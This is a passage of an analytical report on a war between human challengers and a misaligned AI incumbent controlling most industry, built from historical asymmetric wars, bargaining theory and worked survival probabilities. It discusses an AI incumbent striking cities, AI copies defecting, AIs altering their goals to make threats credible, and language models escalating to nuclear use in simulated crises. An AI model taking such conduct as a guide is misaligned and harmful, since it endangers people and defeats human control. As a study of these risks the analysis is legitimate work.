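The argument for deterrence is that the incumbent would have to destroy nearly all of the challenger's weapons on its first attempt, with no way to test the attack beforehand, and it may not know how many weapons there are. The incumbent also loses little by leaving the challenger alone if it is growing at least as fast.

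The argument against treating weapons of mass destruction as equalizers is that several conditions must all hold for them to have that effect. The table shows the effect of changing one condition at a time in the earlier example, where the challenger has 100 weapons.

| Situation | Expected loss | Expected gain | Does deterrence hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 units | 4 units | Yes |
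| The incumbent destroys 98% of the weapons first, instead of 90% | 1 | 4 | No |
| The incumbent has ten times as many sites | 0.5 | 4 | No |
| The challenger retaliates only half the time | 2.5 | 4 | No |
| The incumbent sees a 10% risk of losing everything later | 5 | 14 | No |
| The same risk, but the challenger has 300 weapons | 15 | 14 | Yes |

Gallois's reasoning is weakest when the incumbent risks losing everything later. Hungary was a small prize and no danger to the Soviet Union. A challenger whose industry is growing may be a small prize today but a mortal danger in ten years, so the incumbent could rationally accept heavy losses to be rid of it. A challenger that wants to rely on deterrence therefore has to look both well armed and harmless, which is hard to do while preparing to dislodge the incumbent.

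Deterrence also protects poorly against gradual losses. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how an attacker might take away a defender's power in steps, each too small to justify a nuclear response. If the incumbent seizes half a unit at a time, the challenger has to decide 20 times whether to start a war that would destroy it.

None of this fits into the effectiveness multiplier E, because deterrence prevents the fight instead of improving the odds in it. An estimate can handle it as a separate probability, h, that deterrence lasts for the whole period:

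chance of surviving = h + (1 − h) × p

Here p is the challenger's chance of surviving if war comes anyway, which is 9% at a resource ratio of 10 to 1 with m = 1. If deterrence has a 5% risk of failing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, and the challenger's chance of surviving that decade is about 64%. If the yearly risk is 20%, the challenger's chance falls to 19%. No data can settle which yearly risk is more accurate for an AI incumbent, but even at 20% the challenger is about twice as likely to survive as it would be without the weapons.

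The challenger's nuclear weapons should add little or nothing to its estimated chance of dislodging the incumbent, and the incumbent's own weapons should reduce that chance. An incumbent about to lose its last factories has little reason to hold back, and the challenger still has cities full of people that the incumbent could strike.

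## Checking the estimate against wars that weaker powers won or survived

The ratio form gives a challenger outweighed ten to one a 9% chance of winning if m = 1 and a 1% chance if m = 2. Past wars between very unequal powers provide an independent check on these estimates and show which offsets saved the weaker side.

### Unequal wars since 1800

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) compiled the best-known list of such wars. He measured each side's power as its population multiplied by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because a great power has commitments elsewhere. He counted a war as asymmetric if the stronger side still led by at least 5 to 1, which is 10 to 1 before the halving. A side with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers reaches 10 to 1, so the threshold is much lower than a tenfold lead in both.

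The weaker side avoided defeat in 57 (29%) of the 196 wars for which he lists an outcome. The table groups the wars by the year they began.

| Wars that began in | Number of wars | Weaker side avoided defeat | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 32 | 4 | 13% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 15 | 19% |
| 1900–1949 | 42 | 15 | 36% |
| 1950–1998 | 44 | 23 | 52% |

Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as failures for the stronger side, so these shares are closer to the weaker side's chance of surviving than to its chance of dislodging its opponent. At 3.2 to 1, the ratio form with m = 1 gives the weaker side 24%, which is not far from the overall average. The ratio form cannot explain the last row, because if both sides are equally effective, no positive value of m gives the weaker side a better than even chance. Something other than the resource ratio decided many of the wars after 1950.

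### Opposing strategies

Arreguín-Toft argues that the weaker side does well when one side uses a direct strategy and the other an indirect one. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one attacks the enemy's will to keep fighting. For the weaker side, the indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare. For the stronger side, it is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly through attacks on civilians.

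The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which both sides chose the same approach, because nothing offset its advantage in power. The weaker side avoided defeat in 63% of the wars in which they chose opposite approaches. These wars lasted 4.9 years on average instead of 2.7, and a public that expected a quick victory loses patience with a long war. After 1945 many rebel movements copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla methods while the great powers trained for tank battles, so Arreguín-Toft expects opposite approaches to become more common and the weak to succeed more often.

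Judging by his own figures, this seems to explain only a small part of the trend. Opposite approaches rose from 6% of wars in the first half-century to 22% in the last. At the success rates above, that would raise the weaker side's share from about 26% to 33%, but the actual share rose by about 40 percentage points. The 63% is also based on only 22 wars. Of the weaker side's 57 successes, 35 came in wars he classifies as same-approach, which the theory predicts it will lose. The classification is shaky, because his text describes the Vietnam War as one of opposite approaches but his list of cases classifies it as same-approach.

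### Unequal stakes

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, had earlier pointed to what each side stands to lose. The weaker side faces occupation, so it fights a total war. Because the weaker side cannot invade the stronger side's homeland, the stronger side fights a limited war, which competes with everything else its people want. The weaker side wins by wearing down its enemy's political ability to continue, and it can do so despite a military stalemate or even a defeat.

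One of his examples is Indochina, which France held for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 troops there and was losing. The defeat at Dien Bien Phu involved only 3% of them, but afterwards the French government could not send more. Colonial wars of this kind, against France, Britain or Portugal, account for 8 of the 23 successes after 1950 in Arreguín-Toft's list. Portugal gave up three colonies after its army officers overthrew the government in Lisbon in 1974.

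Arreguín-Toft objects that strong powers often believe they have a lot at stake. Britain fought the Boer republics in southern Africa partly because it thought the sea route to India depended on them, and American leaders came to see Vietnam as a test of their credibility everywhere. The stakes were also unequal in the nineteenth century, when the weaker side usually lost. Mack partly answers this by noting that colonial armies won quickly where their opponents met them in open battle, so unequal stakes help only a side that can avoid being crushed at the start.

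### Problems with the count

Population and troop numbers are poor measures of industrial strength. By Arreguín-Toft's measure, China was the stronger side when Britain and France defeated it in 1860, when Japan defeated it in 1895, and when Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. In all three wars the "weak" winner had the more modern industry, so they are not evidence that a challenger with a tenth of its enemy's factories can win.

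The results also depend on when and how a war's outcome is judged. The publisher's summary of Arreguín-Toft's later book, *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), presents Afghanistan in 2002 as a war the United States won in a few months, but the Taliban retook the country in 2021. The 2001 list counts the Chinese civil war of 1930–35 as a victory for the stronger side, although the Communists who escaped went on to win in 1949. It also counts Finland as a loser in 1940, even though Finland remained independent.

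In his review of Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars*, Souva (2007) adds that armies do not choose strategies at random. Geography, technology and the type of government influence both the choice and the result, so a result attributed to strategy may be due to mountainous terrain, for example. He also thinks the book understates the spread of weapons. Arreguín-Toft checks whether another state helped the weaker side, but European arms makers sold to almost anyone, including their own governments' enemies.

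The list leaves out wars that never happened. In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded military bases from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and territory and a base from Finland. The three Baltic states gave in, and the Soviet Union annexed them the next year almost without a fight. Finland refused and fought, so only Finland is on the list, which includes only wars averaging at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. If one weak state had given in for every war on the list, counting those states would lower the weaker side's success rate from 29% to about 15%. The omission can also make the rate too low, because a weak state that deters an attack survives without a war and isn't counted. Nobody has a reliable count of either group.

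### Seven wars compared

The ratios in this table use whatever measure is available, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Weaker side | Ratio against it | Outcome | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 1939–40 | 46 to 1 in population, nearly 30 to 1 in GDP | Stayed independent, lost about a tenth of its territory | Terrain and winter, and a Soviet decision to settle |
| North Vietnam, 1965–75 | About 10 to 1 in both population and armed forces | The United States left, and the North took the South | American loss of will, Soviet and Chinese supplies |
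| Afghan resistance, 1979–89 | Between 15 and 20 to 1 in population | The Soviet Union left | Outside supplies, mountains, Soviet loss of will |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | About 12 to 1 in GDP | Undecided, holds about four-fifths of its territory | Outside supplies, successful defence |
| Confederacy, 1861–65 | 2.4 to 1 in population, about 10 to 1 in manufacturing | Destroyed | The Union kept fighting, and no ally came |
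| Germany, 1941–45 | 2 to 3 to 1 in GDP, for the two coalitions | Defeated and occupied | The Allies mobilized fully |
| Japan, 1941–45 | More than 5 to 1 in GDP, against the United States alone | Defeated and occupied | The United States mobilized fully |

Finland fought for 105 days. Soviet columns could advance through the northern forests only along a few narrow roads, where Finnish ski troops split them up and destroyed them piece by piece. The Soviet Union never committed its full strength. By the end it had roughly 760,000 men at the front, a little over twice the Finnish army. Once reorganised, this force was enough, and in February 1940 its massed artillery broke through the main defences near Leningrad. Finland made peace in March with its reserves almost gone. Stalin had set up a puppet government for the whole country but dropped it, partly because he feared that Britain and France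 would intervene. Finland survived because its troops' skill and the terrain slowed the Soviet advance and led to heavy Soviet losses, and because the Soviet Union then decided to stop.

North Vietnam is the case nearest to ten to one. The United States had 194 million people to North Vietnam's 19 million, and 2.5 million in the armed forces to the North's 256,000. With allies included, Arreguín-Toft's formula gives a ratio of 53 to 1. The North did badly in pitched battles, and Arreguín-Toft argues that American forces had defeated it militarily by 1969. But the war lost support in the United States. The attackers in the Tet offensive of 1968 were defeated with heavy losses, but as Mack points out, the US government afterwards refused its generals' request for another 200,000 men, and the president decided not to run again. The United States also held back because it feared that China would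 enter the war, so part of the North's protection came from a third power.

The Afghan resistance had mountainous terrain, bases in Pakistan and a lot of foreign help. The United States and Saudi Arabia paid for weapons that Pakistan distributed, including, from 1986, shoulder-fired missiles that threatened Soviet helicopters. The Soviet Union kept only about 100,000 troops in Afghanistan, out of armed forces of several million, and withdrew them by February 1989. The government it left behind held Kabul for three more years and fell in 1992, after Moscow stopped supplying it. Outside help was therefore decisive for both Afghan sides. The war killed perhaps a million Afghans, and a challenger trying to protect people might not accept losses on that scale.

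### Ukraine up to December 2026

Ukraine's position is close to that of the ten-to-one challenger. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI puts Russia's military spending in 2025 at $190 billion, or 7.5% of its GDP, and Ukraine's at $84.1 billion, or 40%. By these figures, Russia's economy is about 12 times as large as Ukraine's, but Russia outspends Ukraine by only 2.3 to 1. If Russia doubled its share to 15%, the spending ratio would be 4.5 to 1.

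Ukraine can devote 40% of its GDP to the war because other countries help pay for the rest of its budget and supply weapons it cannot make. According to the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker*, European institutions allocated nearly €11 billion through a new loan in May and June 2026, and Europe's military aid still relied heavily on American weapons.

Russia controls about a fifth of Ukraine, including Crimea, according to LBC's *Could the war in Ukraine be over in 2027?*. It took some 5,300 square kilometres in 2025 but has made almost no net gain in 2026, as Ynet's *החזית קפואה, המלחמה בוערת* (2026) reports. In September and October it lost more ground than it took. An analyst quoted in Cole's *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* (2026) attributes this to Ukrainian strikes on depots, headquarters and drone operators well behind the front. A new Russian push toward the Donbas town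 of Dobropillia had failed to break through by the start of December, though both armies still had reserves to send, according to Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026).

Both sides have suffered heavy casualties in the stalemate. Ynet cites *The Economist*'s estimate of 1.4 to 2.1 million Russian casualties and an estimate of 525,000 to 625,000 Ukrainian ones from CSIS, a Washington think tank. These estimates imply between 2.2 and 4 Russian casualties for each Ukrainian one. Russia had about 3.5 times Ukraine's population before the invasion, so Ukraine may be suffering casualties at least as fast as Russia relative to its population.

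Talks in Abu Dhabi in November produced a prisoner exchange but no movement on territory. President Zelensky is ready to freeze the war along the present front, according to *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands* (Zoria, 2026). Such a deal would preserve most of Ukraine but leave Russia holding the territory it has taken, so Ukraine would have succeeded in surviving but not in dislodging Russia.

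### Early victories that did not last

The Confederacy, the eleven slave-holding states that broke away from the United States, won several battles against larger armies in 1862 and 1863. It had about 9 million people, more than a third of them enslaved. The Union had 22 million and made about nine-tenths of the country's manufactured goods. Confederate leaders hoped that Britain would intervene or that northern voters would tire of the war. Britain stayed out. Voters might have given up in 1864, but the Union captured Atlanta in September and Lincoln won re-election in November. The Confederacy collapsed the next spring.

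Japan made a similar bet. It conquered Malaya, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies within about six months, and its planners expected the United States to negotiate rather than fight a long war to retake them. The attack on Pearl Harbor made negotiation much less likely, because it convinced Americans that their security was at stake. Germany had reached the outskirts of Moscow by the end of 1941, but its enemies also kept fighting, until they had occupied Germany.

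These three losers mostly faced smaller ratios than the four sides that survived. The outcomes depended on how much of its strength the stronger side committed. The United States spent 42% of its national income on the Second World War at the peak, whereas in Vietnam it sent about half a million troops and kept most of its economy out of the war. A weaker side can survive a raw ratio of 10 or even 40 to 1 if its opponent uses a small part of its strength, but can lose at 3 to 1 if its opponent uses nearly all of it.

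### What saved the weaker side

We can sort the causes into four kinds:

- **Loss of will.** This decided the outcome in Vietnam and contributed to it in Afghanistan. In Finland, the stronger side settled for part of what it wanted.
- **Outside supply.** North Vietnam, the Afghan resistance and Ukraine all depended on it. Finland received some weapons and volunteers, but too few to change the result.
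- **Distance and terrain.** Forests and winter delayed the Soviet army in Finland, and mountains and jungle hid fighters in Afghanistan and Vietnam. Ukraine's open country offers less help, although fortified cities have slowed the Russian advance.
- **Battlefield superiority alone.** None of the four cases rests on this.

The causes overlap, and historians might weigh them differently. Outside supply is not always necessary. Arreguín-Toft found that weaker sides without it were still three times as likely to succeed when the two sides' approaches differed as when they matched.

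The clearest case of battlefield superiority in his longer list is Israel's victory over Egypt, Syria and Jordan in June 1967. Israel had less than a tenth of their combined population. It destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground on the first morning and won the war in six days. But it mobilized a far larger share of its people than its enemies did, so the armies were much closer in size than the populations. It also flew modern French aircraft. Israel took the Sinai, the West Bank and the Golan Heights but did not try to take over Egypt or Syria.

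Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 is a weaker candidate. Japan won nearly every major battle, but Russia had to supply its army over a single railway thousands of kilometres long and faced a revolution at home. Japan had almost run out of money when the two sides made peace.

### Taking over the stronger side

Very few weaker powers have come to rule the stronger power's home territory. In the wars that Mack examined, none of the insurgents could even invade it. Among the 57 successes in Arreguín-Toft's list, two are clear cases of the weaker side taking the stronger side's capital and keeping it. Fidel Castro's rebels took Havana in 1959, and Eritrean and Ethiopian rebels together brought down the government in Addis Ababa in 1991. Both were wars within a state, where soldiers could desert or change sides. Some winners took a large piece of the enemy's territory but not its capital, as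 Texas did against Mexico in 1836.

The Chinese Communists are probably the best modern counterexample. In 1934 and 1935 they fled across China on the Long March, which perhaps a tenth of them completed. Japan's invasion then weakened the Nationalist government while the Communists recruited and armed a much larger force in the countryside. They then fought to replace that government, and by 1949 they held the whole mainland.

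Older history has more extreme cases. The Manchus, who numbered perhaps a million or fewer, conquered a Chinese empire of well over 100 million people in the seventeenth century. But Chinese rebels had already taken Beijing in 1644, a Ming general let the Manchus through the Great Wall, and Chinese soldiers did much of the later fighting for them. The Mongols also conquered China with a far smaller population, but it took them most of the thirteenth century, and they too used Chinese troops, engineers and ships.

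Alexander the Great came closer to winning by battlefield superiority alone. He entered the Persian Empire in 334 BC with about 40,000 men, beat larger armies led by its king, and held the main capitals within four years. But Babylon and Susa surrendered to him without a fight, and he kept many Persian governors in office. Each of these conquerors grew stronger by taking over working cities, treasuries or armies, so a challenger could copy them only if it could quickly put captured industry to use.

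Weaker powers achieved takeovers in two of the 196 wars, or about 1%, and avoided defeat in 29%. The basic ratio form can't produce both figures at the same resource ratio with a single value of m, but the version with draws can. If the typical war on the list was about as unequal as Vietnam, with R near 10, an m of 1.2 and a c of about 6 reproduce both figures. If the typical ratio was only 3.2, m has to be about 2.4. The 1% figure probably understates the chances of a weaker side that sets out to dislodge its enemy, because most of the weaker powers on the list wanted only to be left alone.

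## Which lessons from human wars carry over to AI-run industry

Most weaker sides that survived past wars did so because the stronger side lost the will to fight, because outsiders supplied them, or both. A challenger facing an AI incumbent may get neither. Many of the numbers used so far, including the skill multipliers and the estimate of m from battles, also come from human wars. They rest on assumptions about soldiers, workers and governments that may not hold for AI-run industry.

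### Soldiers, workers and voters

In human wars, soldiers tire and the public can refuse to go on. An AI incumbent has no soldiers or voters, so a challenger can't outlast it as North Vietnam outlasted the United States. The incumbent may still stop if it would lose more by fighting than the prize is worth. The challenger does have a public, which may want to give up after years in shelters, and this difference favours the incumbent.

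Binder argues that automation breaks the link between population and military power. Poor but populous countries could once make up for a lack of machines with soldiers, but a small state with an automated industrial base could field far more firepower than a populous state without one. A challenger that protects billions of people would gain little fighting strength from them and would still have to feed them.

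The same change affects each side's internal politics. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder thinks this need gave citizens leverage over their rulers. Rulers funded by oil can already ignore their people, and he warns that full automation could put every state's rulers in the same position. The challenger's people could not end a war by refusing to work or fight, so they would have to rely on their AI being aligned enough to stop when they ask.

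People living under the incumbent would lose their leverage too, because a strike cannot shut down a power plant that has no workers. But automation might be incomplete. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. An incumbent at that stage would be seriously vulnerable, since the challenger could stop production by persuading those workers to leave.

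### Skill, training and command

Human skill takes years to build and is lost when the person dies. By 1944 Japan had lost most of its experienced naval pilots and was sending out replacements with far less training. An AI-run side can load its best pilot into every new aircraft, so when one is shot down it loses only the machine. This helps a challenger that suffers heavy losses. It also helps an incumbent that mobilizes late, because it can use new weapons without first training crews.

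Copying also reduces how long any tactical advantage lasts. Suppose the challenger starts a two-year war with a method that triples its effectiveness. Its average multiplier over the war is 3 if the incumbent needs the whole two years to learn the method, but 1.04 if the incumbent learns it and installs it everywhere in two weeks. A skill multiplier taken from human armies is therefore too high for a long war unless the incumbent cannot see or copy the challenger's methods.

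A human commander sees only part of a large war and has to trust subordinates, so big armies waste some of their strength. An incumbent whose copies share one goal could shift forces between sites much faster than a human army could, which would make it harder for the challenger to defeat the incumbent's separated groups one at a time.

Copies might not keep sharing one goal, though. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a population of AI systems in which variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster unless something reliably punishes them. Mohseni asks whether AI systems stay aligned with people, but an incumbent running thousands of distant sites could have similar trouble with its own copies. A challenger might then be able to bargain with a breakaway faction, which would be a rare substitute for an outside ally.

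### Replacing what the war destroys

Human economies grow slowly, so bomb damage can set them back for years. An economy growing at 3% a year needs about three and a half years to replace a lost tenth of its capital, while one that doubles every year needs eight weeks. Fast recovery favours the larger side when both lose the same amount. If both sides double every year and each loses 5 units, the larger incumbent recovers within weeks, but a challenger that started with 10 units needs a year.

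### Would the war stay limited?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that a war between AI systems and people would be unusually hard to limit. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who explained limits on war by focal points. These are conspicuous lines, such as a coast or the difference between nuclear and ordinary bombs, that each side expects the other to respect. Goldstein gives a game with these payoffs to one side:

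| | Enemy fights a limited war | Enemy fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| It fights a limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| It fights a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Each side does best by matching the other. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the enemy is more likely than not to hold back too. A focal point can create that confidence, but often only if each side can answer a violation in kind. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no civilians, no cities and no fear of disease, and that their data centres may stand inside human cities. He concludes that such a war might become total even if both sides wanted to avoid that.

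His argument covers AI systems about as powerful as humans. He excludes much stronger ones because the stronger side loses less in a conflict as the gap in power grows. An incumbent with ten times its enemy's resources could still suffer serious losses, so the argument is relevant here.

Part of the problem disappears between two AI-run bases. Both own mines, power plants and chip factories, so each can answer an attack on these in kind. The exception is an attack on the challenger's people, because the incumbent has nothing similar to lose. A coast or a mountain range could serve as a border, and both sides may want to keep orbit free of debris.

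Goldstein mentions a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard to publish "price lists" for military actions. The challenger could announce such a list, naming for each human city a computing cluster it would destroy if the incumbent attacked that city. The list would protect the cities only if the challenger could destroy the clusters and the incumbent valued each cluster more than the gain from attacking the matching city.

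Experiments with language models give a little evidence about restraint between AI systems. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, with two players in each. On each turn, both players announced an intention and privately chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, and threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. The taboo on nuclear weapons did not prevent nuclear escalation, although all-out attacks were rare. Deadlines changed behaviour greatly. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a time limit.

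The models played roles loosely based on the Cold War, in games that always produced a winner, so their choices are weak evidence of how an AI would act with its own factories at stake. They are still a reason not to assume that AI systems will respect human limits by default.

### Would superintelligent sides fight at all?

Two superintelligent sides might foresee how a war would end, agree on terms that reflect the result, and avoid the fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) tries to explain why rational human states ever fail to reach such a deal. He imagines two players who can divide $100 by agreement, or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69.

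In the running example, suppose each side would lose the equivalent of 5 units by fighting a war to the finish, and the winner would take all 110. With m = 1, the challenger's 1 in 11 chance of winning is worth 10 units, or 5 after subtracting its losses from the fighting. It prefers any peace that leaves it more than 5 units, and the incumbent prefers any peace that leaves the challenger less than 15. Both therefore prefer the existing division, in which the challenger has 10 units, to war. With m = 2, the incumbent would rather fight than leave the challenger more than about 6 units, so the challenger would lose about 4 of its 10 units even in a peaceful settlement.

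Foresight can therefore prevent a war without protecting the weaker side. Mohseni argues, in the case of people and AI, that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed. In Mohseni's model, a deal with an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them can leave people as well off as before only if they can destroy a larger share of the AI's potential output than the share of resources they need. By that rule, a challenger that wants to keep 10 of the 110 units must be able to inflict losses of more than 9%.

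Secrets can prevent a deal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Fearon explains that Japan could not correct the Russian view because Russia had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japan's forces, and revealing the war plan might have ruined it.

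A challenger with hidden factories has the same problem, because revealing them to prove its strength would make them targets. If it expects a 40% chance of winning, while the incumbent, unaware of the factories, puts its own chance at 95%, the challenger would insist on at least 39 units and the incumbent on at least 99.5. Those demands total 138.5 units, but only 110 are available.

Fearon distinguishes between disagreements caused by secrets and disagreements caused by the errors people make when they reason about a complicated world from the same facts. Superintelligent sides should make fewer such errors, and so have fewer disagreements, but they cannot deduce the location of a factory that leaves no trace.

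AI systems may also be able to share secrets in ways that governments can't. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that two AIs could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and send back only what a bargain requires. They could also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. However, a threatened side might not have time to design a more transparent successor. AI systems might also be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect each other reliably, and each would have to verify that the other had revealed its real secrets.

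### Promises that neither side can trust

Even with no secrets, war can break out because a side that is growing stronger cannot promise to ignore its future strength. In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks now if

δ × p2 − p1 > c × (1 − δ)²

In this war, p1 is the challenger's chance of winning today, and p2 is its chance from next year onwards. δ is the weight the incumbent gives to next year compared with this year. c is the incumbent's loss from fighting, measured in years of owning everything.

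If δ is 0.9, owning everything forever is worth ten times as much as owning it for one year. If the incumbent would lose a fifth of that total value in a war, it should attack when it expects the challenger's chance of winning to rise from 9% to more than about 12%. With m = 1, this happens when the resource ratio falls from 10 to about 7. If δ is 0.99 and the incumbent would still lose a fifth of the total, a fall to 9.7 is enough. These thresholds are rough because the model allows only one shift in power and assumes the growing side makes all the demands. But they suggest that an incumbent that plans far ahead would tolerate very little catching up.

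Fearon stresses that a declining side may attack even if it does not fear a later attack, because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger. A growing side can sometimes prevent this by giving up part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. A challenger could offer to stop growing or hand over new factories. This might save it but would end its hopes of dislodging the incumbent.

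Such concessions can also invite further demands. Finland refused to give up some small islands near Leningrad in 1939 partly because it did not trust Stalin to stop there. An indivisible prize, such as an irreplaceable chip plant, creates a similar problem. The two sides could draw lots for it, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result. Powell (2006) therefore treats indivisible prizes as commitment problems.

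In Fearon's model, no peace is stable when the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined war costs. Suppose the challenger would win 30% of the time if it struck first and 5% if the incumbent did. Striking first is then worth 25% of the prize, while war costs of 5 units each total only 9% of it. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own, but these advantages leave fewer deals that both sides can trust.

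AI systems might be better than people at making binding commitments. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an AI might change its own goals so that others believe its promises and threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the same ability enables extortion and brinkmanship. Clifton adds that two AIs could each commit to a demand before learning of the other's commitment. If the demands were incompatible, perfect credibility would make war harder to avoid.

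Work on rivalry between states is also cautious about promises. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that no realistic commitment can change the incentives of states whose survival is at stake. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is more hopeful that the United States could credibly promise not to trample its rivals after gaining a decisive advantage in AI, but suggests that such promises would work best when rivals are uncertain about the danger. They would probably work less well on a challenger facing a misaligned AI that already controls most industry, since that challenger has much less reason to doubt the danger.

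### What still holds

Physical limits would constrain AI-run forces as they constrain human ones. Nearly all the electricity that a data centre uses becomes heat, so a buried one that draws a gigawatt would have to warm about 24 tonnes of water by 10°C every second to stay cool. Distance weakens a human army, and Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent in a war with AI systems. Software can run almost anywhere, but mines and missile factories have fixed locations, and their products have to be transported. A signal can reach the far side of the Earth in about a tenth of a second, so delay hardly matters at that distance, although jamming can still isolate a force.

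Models built on cost and distance should therefore transfer better than those built on morale. Lanchester's equations may even suit machines better than people, because they assume that forces fight to the last unit, which machines can do, while human units usually stop fighting much earlier. The values researchers fitted to human battles are less reliable. A battle in which the larger force panicked makes numbers look less important than they would be between machines, which is another reason to use a higher m. Prices and weapons could change several times during a war between fast-growing economies, so cost-based models also need new inputs.

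| Assumption from human wars | Likely change | Effect on the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Forces tire and publics withdraw consent | Only the challenger still has a public | Worse, especially in a long war |
| People must be fed and trained | Neither side needs workers or soldiers, but the challenger still has people to feed | Worse, because people cost resources and add little strength |
| Skill is scarce and slow to copy | All copies can learn within days or weeks | Mixed: it keeps its skill after losses, but the enemy soon copies its methods |
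| Commanders cannot control everything | One AI can direct forces at many sites | Worse, unless the incumbent's copies split |
| Capital takes decades to replace | Replacement takes months | Worse if both sides lose equal amounts |
| Wars stay limited | Limits may protect machines but not people | Worse for surviving |
| Distance and secrecy hamper attackers | Little change | Better for surviving, worse for dislodging |

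Past success rates therefore overstate the weaker side's chances in this war. In Arreguín-Toft's list, the weaker side won 17% of wars before 1900 and 44% since then. The earlier rate is probably the better guide because public opinion had less influence on most of those wars, although the great powers' lead in weapons was also often larger then, which may explain part of the difference. The takeover rate of about 1% may also be too high, because it rests on two civil wars. The nearest equivalent to soldiers changing sides would be taking over the software that runs the incumbent's forces.

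## A worked estimate for three sizes of disadvantage

The estimate starts from the ratio of the resources that the two sides commit to the war, which we set at 3, 10 and 100 to 1. These ratios correspond to head starts of about 1.6, 3.3 and 6.6 years if both sides began at the same size, double every year and commit the same share of their resources. The ratio in the running example is also near 3 to 1 before the incumbent mobilizes.

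### One case in full

The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide the ratio by the challenger's skill multiplier.
2. For surviving, divide by the defensive multiplier as well. For dislodging, multiply by it.
3. Put the result, r, into the ratio-form contest function, p = 1 ÷ (1 + r^m).

Suppose the incumbent commits ten times as much as the challenger, the challenger's skill is worth 2, and defending is worth 3 to either side.

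- **Surviving:** 10 ÷ 2 ÷ 3 = 1.7, so the challenger fights as if outweighed 1.7 to 1. Its chance is 38% at m = 1 and 26% at m = 2.
- **Dislodging:** 10 ÷ 2 × 3 = 15, so it fights as if outweighed 15 to 1. Its chance is 6% at m = 1 and 0.4% at m = 2.

These are the chances of winning two separate fights, one over the challenger's base and one over the incumbent's. If the incumbent attacks first, the challenger has to win both to take over. At m = 1, its chance of winning both is about 2%, assuming the first fight leaves the ratio unchanged.

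The basic formula also leaves out draws. In the version that allows them, with m = 1 and c = 2, the challenger's chance of surviving rises from 38% to 55%, and its chance of dislodging the incumbent falls from 6% to 3%.

### Low, middle and high multipliers

The earlier sections suggested 1, 1.5 and 3 as low, middle and high values for skill, and the same three values suit defence on ordinary or fortified ground. A high defensive multiplier helps the challenger survive but makes its opponent harder to dislodge, so the table combines the values by how much they favour the challenger. Each cell gives the chance at m = 1, then at m = 2.

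| Ratio and aim | Least favourable | Middle | Most favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1, surviving | 25%, 10% | 43%, 36% | 75%, 90% |
| 3 to 1, dislodging | 10%, 1% | 25%, 10% | 50%, 50% |
| 10 to 1, surviving | 9%, 1% | 18%, 5% | 47%, 45% |
| 10 to 1, dislodging | 3%, 0.1% | 9%, 1% | 23%, 8% |
| 100 to 1, surviving | 1%, 0.01% | 2%, 0.05% | 8%, 0.8% |
| 100 to 1, dislodging | 0.3%, 0.001% | 1%, 0.01% | 3%, 0.1% |

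At 3 to 1, the challenger can be a clear favourite to survive or a clear outsider, depending on the multipliers. At 100 to 1, its chance is at most 8%, even with the most favourable values. The most favourable column requires both a skill multiplier of 3 and suitable ground. If each has a one in five chance and they are independent, the challenger gets both only one time in 25.

Army planners often use more generous figures for defence. Military History Online's *Mastering the Correlation of Forces* lists the ratios at which a force can plan to defend as 1 to 2.5 in a hasty position, 1 to 3 in a prepared one, and 1 to 6 if it only has to delay the enemy. A defensive multiplier of 6 would raise the challenger's chance of surviving in the full case to 55% at m = 1. But a delaying force gives up ground to gain time, and the challenger's factories are on that ground. The same list recommends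 a ratio of 18 to 1 for the leading troops that break through a prepared position.

### Letting the ratio change

The estimates so far assume that the war starts today. If the two bases grow at different speeds, the ratio at the start of the war depends on when it starts, as in the catch-up formula. The next table uses the full case (skill 2, defence 3, 10 to 1 today) but assumes three years of peace before the war, during which the incumbent's base doubles every year.

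| Challenger's growth | Ratio after three years | Surviving (m = 1, m = 2) | Dislodging (m = 1, m = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% slower, because it supports people | 19 to 1 | 24%, 9% | 3%, 0.1% |
| Same as the incumbent | 10 to 1 | 38%, 26% | 6%, 0.4% |
| Doubles every nine months | 5 to 1 | 55%, 59% | 12%, 2% |
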